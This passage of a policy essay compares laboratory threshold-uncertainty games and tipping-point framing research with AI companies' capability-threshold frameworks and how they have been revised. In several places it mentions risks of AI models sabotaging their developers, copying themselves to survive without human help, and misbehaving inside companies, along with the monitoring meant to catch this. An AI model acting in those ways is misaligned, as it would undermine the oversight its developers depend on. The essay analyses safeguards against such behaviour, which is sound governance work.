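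A player who paid a fair share of the target, €20, had €20 left to take home. A player who paid nothing, in a group that missed the target, could expect to take home €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Reaching the target therefore made clear financial sense only at 90%, and even then half the groups fell short.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew about the danger point. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and ran four versions of a new game, each with ten groups of ten. A player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group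 target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss, and the other two failed because a single player in each bought far fewer chips than pledged. In another version, the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which a spinning wheel set between €10 and €20 after they had bought their chips. All ten groups in this version avoided the loss.

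Cooperation collapsed when the wheel instead set the threshold, at anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and average contributions fell to 77 chips, from 151 in the version with a known threshold. Nine groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the loss did about as badly. Evidently, players could cooperate without knowing how large the loss would be, as long as they knew the threshold.

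### Why a known threshold makes cooperation pay

The prices in the game explain this result. Without a threshold, a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to them, so a selfish player buys none. But the chip returns €0.50 to the ten players together, so the group does best if everyone buys all ten cheap chips. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by not buying, yet all of them end up worse off than if everyone had bought. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.50 in total, so buying one loses money even for the group.

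Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and nine players have bought 15 chips each, making 135. The tenth player can reach the threshold by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6. Buying none would save the €6 but lose €0.75 in returns and €15 for missing the threshold. Even a selfish player would buy the chips, because the group misses the threshold without all 15.

But if the other nine buy nothing, a lone player can add only 20 chips and has no reason to buy any. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Players end with €32.50 each if they all contribute their share and €16 if nobody contributes. Economists call this a coordination game. Everyone prefers the same outcome and needs only to be confident that the others will do their part, which is why pledges help. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies this to China and the United States.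 If catastrophe is unavoidable unless both cut emissions, each has reason to cut its own once it is confident that enough others will.

An uncertain threshold removes this incentive because any one missing chip is very unlikely to cause the disaster, though the loss would be as large as before. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely, and the group is on course to buy 200 chips and be completely safe. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 but raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That increase costs the player €0.15 on average, and the player also loses the chip's €0.05 return. All ten players have the same reason to buy fewer, although each of those chips is worth €2 to the group.

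### How much uncertainty cooperation can bear

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same reasoning to predict how precisely players must know the threshold. If its possible values span w chips, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by 1/w. Let X be the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the return on it to each player. Buying the chip pays when

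b + X/w ≥ c,

which is the same as

w ≤ X/(c − b).

With these prices the limit is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips, so cooperation should succeed if the range is ten chips wide and fail if it is twenty. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with 100 students playing each.

| Possible thresholds | Value to its buyer of one more expensive chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
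|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was ten chips wider, every group suffered it. Better forecasts may therefore do almost nothing to increase cooperation until they bring uncertainty below the limit.

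The limit also rises in proportion to the loss. If players stood to lose €150 each, cooperation should survive a range of about 158 chips. The worst AI outcomes would do far more harm than any delay, but this may not secure cooperation, because each player acts on the loss he or she expects. A sceptic who expected to lose only €5 would stop contributing once the range exceeded about five chips. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the size of the loss uncertain, all players faced the same odds. AI developers disagree about the odds, so they may not cooperate as successfully as those groups did.

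### Gradual danger against an uncertain threshold

The games also allow a rough comparison between a continuous danger and one with a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, had 100 students play with no threshold and compared the results with those of their 2012 groups. The average group bought 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain threshold and 151 with a known threshold.

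Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that talk of "dangerous" climate change has probably led countries to cut emissions somewhat more than if they had thought the danger was only gradual. The 28 extra chips helped the players little, however, because the threshold was never below 100. Under an uncertain threshold, players most often bought ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, and only a quarter bought any expensive ones. If AI developers behaved similarly, an uncertain danger point would persuade them to take more of the cheap precautions but still avoid the expensive ones.

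The comparison provides less evidence about framing than it seems to. The players with a threshold could lose a further €15, so they faced a different kind of danger and also had more at stake. A framing experiment would describe the same danger in two ways.

Uncertainty also changed why players made promises. When the threshold was known, 71% said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would really do or to build trust, but when it was uncertain, 66% said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. The groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips against 152, and then bought about half as many. Voluntary safety promises may therefore be a less reliable sign of commitment when nobody knows where the danger lies, because that uncertainty gives companies a reason to promise more than they intend to do.

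### Warnings that arrive partway through

Real planners may learn more about a danger as they approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They used a version of Milinski's game in which groups of six contributed money towards a target over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what they had left if the group missed the target. Some groups knew from the start that the target was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before round six, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

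| What the players knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| The target was $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

Payments jumped in round six after the narrow warning, and over the last five rounds they were significantly higher than in groups without a warning. The wide warning had no significant effect. The success rates are less certain because each version had only ten groups, so the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Even after the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 ($22 a player) that would have made them completely safe.

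An intermediate target may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others that required groups to reach one sum by the middle of the game and a larger one by the end. Payments rose towards the middle, dropped sharply and then rose again, and groups became modestly more likely to reach the final target. This somewhat supports the focus hypothesis, though the drop suggests that people may relax once they meet an interim goal.

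Early habits can also persist. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a computer forced half of each group to pay the maximum for three rounds while the other half paid nothing. Once the players chose for themselves, those who had paid nothing continued to pay less. Groups that could make pledges did much better, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

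### What AI developers would not know

None of these games involved AI, and unlike AI developers, the players knew the target or the range it lay in, the number of rounds left, and the size of the loss or its odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments had treated uncertainty about the threshold as a known probability, but nobody can tell AI developers the odds that a dangerous capability will appear at a particular level of training. The same article reports that people who share a resource of uncertain size tend to overestimate it and take too much. Developers who are unsure where danger begins might similarly overestimate how far they can safely go.

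The games also leave out lead time. A dollar paid in round ten protects the group as well as a dollar paid in round one, and six players who had paid nothing by the halfway point could still reach $120 by paying the maximum in every remaining round. But work on a safeguard that takes six months to build must start at least six months before it is needed, so the games probably understate the risk of waiting.

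The most important difference is that in the laboratory a group that fell short of the threshold automatically suffered a loss, while a company that ignores a trigger may face no consequence, especially if the real danger lies somewhere beyond it. A company can therefore make a trigger very precise without producing the cooperation that a known threshold produced in the experiments.

Climate negotiators had a similar problem. In 2009 governments agreed to keep warming below 2 °C, but Hurlstone and colleagues note that there is no scientific view that dangerous change begins at that temperature. By 2012 the countries' pledges were too small to meet the target. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that agreeing on a target matters less than agreeing on how to enforce it. In their game with thresholds from 100 to 200, a player on course for full cooperation gains €0.80 by holding back an expensive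 chip. A fine of slightly more than €0.80 for each chip held back would make contributing worthwhile, even though nobody knew where the threshold was.

### Messages about climate tipping points

Most people never take part in such negotiations, but their opinions affect what governments do. Climate researchers have therefore studied how the public responds to talk of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Some scientists adopted the term in the 2000s partly because they hoped it would convey urgency.

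*Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,773 people in Britain. A quarter had not heard of any of the ten tipping points on a list. After reading about them, 28.8% expected humanity's response to climate change in general to be effective, but only 20.0% expected this of its response to tipping points. Much of the difference seems to reflect uncertainty rather than fatalism. The share who did not know rose from 10.7% to 15.7%, while the share who expected an ineffective response rose only from 46.1% to 49.2%. Majorities also supported all six responses that Bellamy asked about, from energy efficiency (82.8%) to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth (56.2%).

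Bellamy gave everyone the same information, so the survey cannot show that the idea of a tipping point caused anyone's doubts. People with egalitarian political values were more likely to think that the world would cross tipping points and that these points posed a serious threat.

Earlier studies had mixed results. Bellamy describes a study of 404 cinema-goers who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about a sudden change in ocean currents. After the film, they were more concerned about climate change but thought abrupt changes were less likely and further off than they had before. Another study, of 287 people at a British university, found a strong sense of helplessness about tipping points.

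An online experiment with 381 people, which Bellamy also discusses, came closer to isolating the effect of the framing. Some participants read that warming would continue at a constant rate, and others that it would bring abrupt changes once it passed certain thresholds. Both groups also saw a matching animated graph. Those who read about thresholds rated abrupt changes as more likely (5.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more worried about climate change and did not consider it less controllable. Both groups offered to donate about €7 more from a possible €50 prize than people who had seen no message, so a definite forecast may have made people more generous, with or without a threshold.

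The participants were already very concerned, so their concern had little room to rise. *Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in Norway, where the economy depends on oil and gas and doubts about climate change are fairly common. Only 13% of respondents could name an example or a characteristic of a climate tipping point. Information about tipping points increased concern somewhat more than general information about climate change did, but the effects were very small.

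Both experiments tested a single short message, so they don't show how years of news coverage about thresholds would affect people, or how officials would respond if their job were to prepare for one. But they give little reason to think that describing a danger as a threshold will, on its own, persuade the public to act sooner or make people give up.

### The dispute over the term

Some climate researchers now want their colleagues to use the term "tipping point" much less. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object first that it lumps together different kinds of change. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but not abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-reinforcing.

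The term also implies that a single critical value exists, even if nobody knows it yet. A recent review put the threshold for the collapse of a major Atlantic current between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming. In some climate models, the current collapses in some runs and survives in others, even with identical emissions. If the real current behaves the same way, there is no single threshold for further research to find.

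Kopp and colleagues argue that the term "tipping point" delays action because tipping points are uncertain, global and hard to recognise even while they are happening. Governments tend to change policy after an event that everyone recognises as a crisis, such as a flood or a heatwave, and individuals prepare for threats that seem close and fairly certain. Yudkowsky similarly argues that AGI will have no fire alarm, but Kopp and colleagues draw a different practical conclusion, which is to use floods and heatwaves as occasions to plan for the larger risks as well.

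They also worry that people mistake a policy target for a physical threshold. Governments set the 1.5 °C goal mainly because of the harm further warming would do, yet many people speak of "the 1.5 °C tipping point". Someone who believes this may demand reckless emergency measures to stay below 1.5 °C, or may give up once the world passes it. Scientists may also lose credibility if no visible catastrophe follows. AI developers could face the same problem if the public thought disaster begins at a company's trigger. A model could pass the trigger without visible harm, and people might then wrongly conclude that the safeguards had been unnecessary.

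Kopp and colleagues still accept that precise targets can be useful milestones. They also say that governments could make meaningful use of a tipping point by specifying what they would do if, and only if, they knew they were about to cross it. Such a plan is very close to an if-then commitment.

Timothy Lenton, who helped establish the term in climate science, disagrees with the critique. He says in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire* that tipping points are real and well established, and that readers of the critique might wrongly conclude they don't exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risks. Robert Kopp says in EHN's *Scientists question if ‘tipping points’ help or hinder climate action* that using the framing is a choice. These claims are compatible, because a threshold can exist and still be a poor way to explain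 a risk to the public.

The evidence does not settle which of them is right about the effects. Kopp and colleagues present several of their claims, including the one about giving up, as hypotheses for others to test. In the online experiment, people who read about thresholds felt no less able to help than those who read about steady warming. The evidence that the term works is just as weak. Macneill, Martin and colleagues (*An Up-HILL Battle*, 2026) write that nothing shows tipping-point messages raise people's sense of risk or lead them to act. This is a slight overstatement, given the small effect in Norway.

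Macneill and colleagues held focus groups with 29 staff members at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, where the researchers also work. Participants' emotional reactions depended less on the terms themselves than on what they assumed about timing and likelihood when these weren't stated. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the finding suggests that anyone warning of a threshold should say when it might come and how likely it is. Even specialists had trouble with definitions. A major international climate assessment used the word "collapse" 79 times without defining it.

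### Messages about AI

Critics of AGI-centred planning often argue that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

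This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. It is weaker evidence about governments, because officials and legislators have limited time. A parliament could spend a year debating superintelligence and delay a bill on present harms, even if its voters cared about both.

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and gave them different forecasts of when human-level AI might emerge, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. The dates ranged from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. Their views about when job losses would come did not meaningfully change, and neither did their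 support for government responses such as retraining.

A difference of up to 34 years in the forecast therefore had almost no effect on what people wanted the government to do. This counts against campaigners' expectation that a nearer date will create demand for action. It also counts against a simple version of the delay hypothesis, in which people who hear that AGI is decades away feel free to put off preparing for it. However, respondents may not have believed the forecasts, or one message may have been too weak to outweigh what they had already heard. AI has also improved much since early 2024, so the same dates might have a different effect now.

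The experiment also concerned employment policy rather than safety measures. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes its subject as workplace automation and measures to reduce the resulting unemployment. Governments can reasonably wait for some evidence of job losses before they expand retraining. Sarma and colleagues say that workforce policy can respond to effects that appear in the labour market, but they would base safety and security measures on what models can do. Someone who saw no hurry about retraining might still want developers to test the next model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

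Sarma and colleagues also suggest why dates have so little influence on officials. Officials who read that an event has a 20% chance of happening do not learn whether they could change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that compare the likely results of different policies. Menon and Zhang's participants learned when human-level AI might arrive. That alone gave them little reason to think that retraining would help more in one case than in another.

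War games put players in a position closer to that of officials, because they have to recommend a course of action. In games that Predd, Chessen and Smith described in 2025, the players' advice varied with the definition of AGI and with how much lead time they believed they had. This result bears more directly on safety policy than a survey about jobs does. It also fits the dispute hypothesis, since advisers who look at the same model may recommend different measures because they disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game had no such dispute to settle, because it was clear what counted as a chip.

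## How AI companies write capability thresholds

AI companies try to prevent this kind of dispute by specifying in advance which model capabilities trigger a duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of such thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies share elements such as conditions for halting development and timetables for tests, but each company takes its own approach to risk. The frameworks are voluntary, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

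### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds: High, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger. The harm has to be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

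In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 gave them. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can do all the engineering itself when connected to equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically finds and exploits flaws that are useful in attacks. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

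These definitions are open to dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, points out that the biology threshold could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Karnofsky's version of the same condition included a budget, a time limit and a probability. The post also objects to the word "automates" in the cybersecurity threshold, because a model might make human hackers far more dangerous before it could replace them.

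A model's capability level determines when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft while developing it and against misuse before releasing it. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misbehavior by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI did not specify those safeguards, and its written rule is to halt further development until it does.

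OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still promising that revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after announcing that its Astra model might be at that level. Deferring the revision is a weakness in the framework's design, because the time needed to prepare a safeguard includes the time spent deciding what it must achieve.

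OpenAI runs automated tests before each release of a new leading model, and chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold has been reached. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or outside testing. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse the decision.

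### Anthropic's plans for itself and for everyone

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve on them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
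| A well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same for well-funded attackers, probably with the fourth of RAND's five levels of security |
| A trusted model with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | The model will not do this |
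| AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish reports that outsiders have reviewed | Users, thieves, the company's own staff and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but it will not guarantee the safety of AI that can automate research.

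The recommendations call for a strong argument for safety. Earlier versions of the policy listed controls instead, which Anthropic found too rigid. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge. The change probably produces better safeguards, but it helps less with timing. Engineers can start building listed controls years ahead, but they may not learn what an argument requires until someone tries to write it.

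Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case for a model is good enough. If the case depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

Anthropic's regular risk reports do not coincide with new models, so it must also publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the risks are significantly greater than those it has already described. Staff could therefore use such a model for a month or longer before the public learned of the greater risks.

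### Early warnings and safety margins

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level. A model that sets off the alert might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. According to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan.

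In the earlier calculation, this alert allows for T, the interval between tests, but not for L, the time it takes to build the safeguards. Unless Google DeepMind has already started building them, it could get the warning on time and still finish them too late. Shah and colleagues address this by basing preparation on forecasts.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI research also works as an early warning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety and security that the Critical level will require. It also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

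*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds these provisions weaker than those of the original framework, in which OpenAI (2023) included forecasting among its aims. The post also criticises OpenAI for treating each test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Test results are lower bounds, since users may later get more out of the model, but a company needs an upper bound to show that a model is safe. The post recommends adding a safety margin to each result to allow for abilities the testers failed to bring out.

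Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin between the warning level and the dangerous level, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It tested its models at each fourfold increase, so a model that fell just short of the warning level in one test could be within a factor of 1.5 of the dangerous level by the next. At the ninefold annual growth that Anthropic uses as an example, that would leave about two months to get the results and build the safeguards.

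Anthropic could not tell how large its margin was. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not produce confident predictions. Some tests also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

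The same revision required Anthropic to test for improvements made after pretraining every six months instead of every three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. By the earlier calculation, missing half of a model's ability does slightly more damage than waiting three extra months between tests, so the longer interval was reasonable if it made the tests better.

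Companies have also disagreed about how much progress to allow between tests. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* called this wiser than Anthropic's fourfold interval, because models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and a dangerous ability might conceivably appear over a threefold increase and go unnoticed. Google DeepMind at first aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. In 2025 OpenAI tied its tests to releases instead, with earlier checks for models that might be dangerous during development.

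### When a company cannot rule a capability out

A company can also avoid acting late by committing in advance to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. Anthropic did this in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed it to release or even store a model only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

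OpenAI's framework is less strict as written. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research, and OpenAI did not specify which safeguards apply during that research. In August 2026, however, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was tightening its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), so the first measures came more than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for confirmation.

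This rule is a good answer to Karnofsky's grey zone, in which nobody can prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. But it still depends on a judgement that gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Comparing a new model with an old one is much easier than deciding whether the new one can do a junior researcher's job.

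### AI research at three companies

All three companies have a threshold for AI that takes over AI research, because that could start recursive self-improvement. Their definitions differ considerably.

| Company and version | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
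| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI |

If using a model for AI research tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed. The same model would not be Critical under OpenAI's speed test, which requires progress to be five times as fast. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether tripling was "substantial".

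These differences compound, so they are larger than they look. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year. At double speed it would grow 81-fold (9²), and at five times the speed about 59,000-fold (9⁵). OpenAI's speed test also gives late warning. If "several months" means three, the company would make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting the test. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent, which should give earlier warning if people can agree on what counts as superhuman.

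The definitions also have different consequences. At OpenAI, a model that is High in this area requires only better security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively argues that it should also require protection against the model itself, since OpenAI would be relying on the model to build its successors. If a model is Critical, the rule to halt development applies. When a model reaches Anthropic's threshold, the plans and recommendations in Anthropic's table apply, as does outside review of any risk report from which the company has removed important information.

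Anthropic has repeatedly revised its capability threshold for AI research. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up AI progress. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, although its sabotage threshold covers some of the same risks. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

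Anthropic's February 2026 version of the threshold referred to AI squeezing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI had doubled either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress, which is harder to double because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research a great deal but other things slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect an acceleration. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

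Under the dispute hypothesis, definitions should shift as a duty gets close, and this one did. The wording may matter a lot, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, although METR and Anthropic may measure progress differently. Anthropic describes its changes as mostly clarifications, and some ambiguities may well become visible only when a model is near the threshold. Still, on both points it chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet.

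### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework also covered persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. The company removed this category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate misuse.

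Under the new framework, OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new since 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last criterion favours dangers that occur as distinct events. Manipulation could do damage gradually, over millions of conversations, none of which causes a catastrophe. Karnofsky identified the same limitation in if-then commitments, so OpenAI had a sound reason for leaving persuasion out of a system of thresholds. But that does not make the danger less serious, and a company can easily neglect a risk that has no threshold when its other risks have deadlines.

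*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed with the removal but expressed some concern about models that manipulate or deceive. In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation. New legal requirements in California and the EU have since led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced as an explanation of how it meets those requirements, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

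In 2025, OpenAI also gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds and, for the first time, set out safeguards against misbehaving models inside the company. But it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, arguing that nobody can study them fully without classified information.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The critical post replied that this phrase could apply to any level of danger and does not indicate how much assurance is enough. The framework lists evidence OpenAI might consider, such as the results of paying outsiders to break its safeguards, but does not specify what results would be sufficient. OpenAI had also promised in 2023 that independent auditors would check its test results. It now uses outside testers when it thinks a release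 warrants them. The post calls this "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change, show that overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other company. The post supported these conditions but expressed doubt that OpenAI would keep them.

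### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, grouped models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic loosened some of the conditions before it changed that promise. Initially, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have required the next level of safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability was less dangerous than it had assumed, and made it a checkpoint that required only more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded state weapons programmes. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models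 reached the level below. That commitment would have forced it to prepare early.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the safeguards for its third level and narrowed the security standard that went with them. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that they were more likely to get around its filters than to steal it. The argument is plausible, but readers cannot tell whether the company changed its mind about the threat or found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

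The February 2026 rewrite replaced the promise to pause with commitments that depend on competitors. The most important ones apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
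- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, so Anthropic would be free to continue in the situation where competition puts the most pressure on safety. The company gives this situation as its reason for the change, arguing that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and those that stopped would lose their ability to do safety research. In April Anthropic added that it could still choose to pause in other circumstances, and in July it said it would "strongly consider" doing so.

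Mowshowitz considers this a abandoned promise. The new commitments resemble the conditional cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. But to tell whether the commitments apply, Anthropic needs strong evidence about its competitors' private safety work, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

Some of the rules Anthropic added in 2026 are stricter. The company must now publish its overall assessment of the risk from its models, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review. These rules make it harder for the company to cross a threshold quietly, but they do not require it to stop.

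### From model thresholds to training runs

OpenAI has been moving part of its policy away from capability thresholds since August 2026. When a model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, the company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. This trigger is easier to apply than a description such as "many hardened critical systems", because the company can run both models on the same tests.

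OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further by proposing that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The aim is to work towards safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The requirement starts with the training run, so developers don't first have to decide whether the model is High or Critical.

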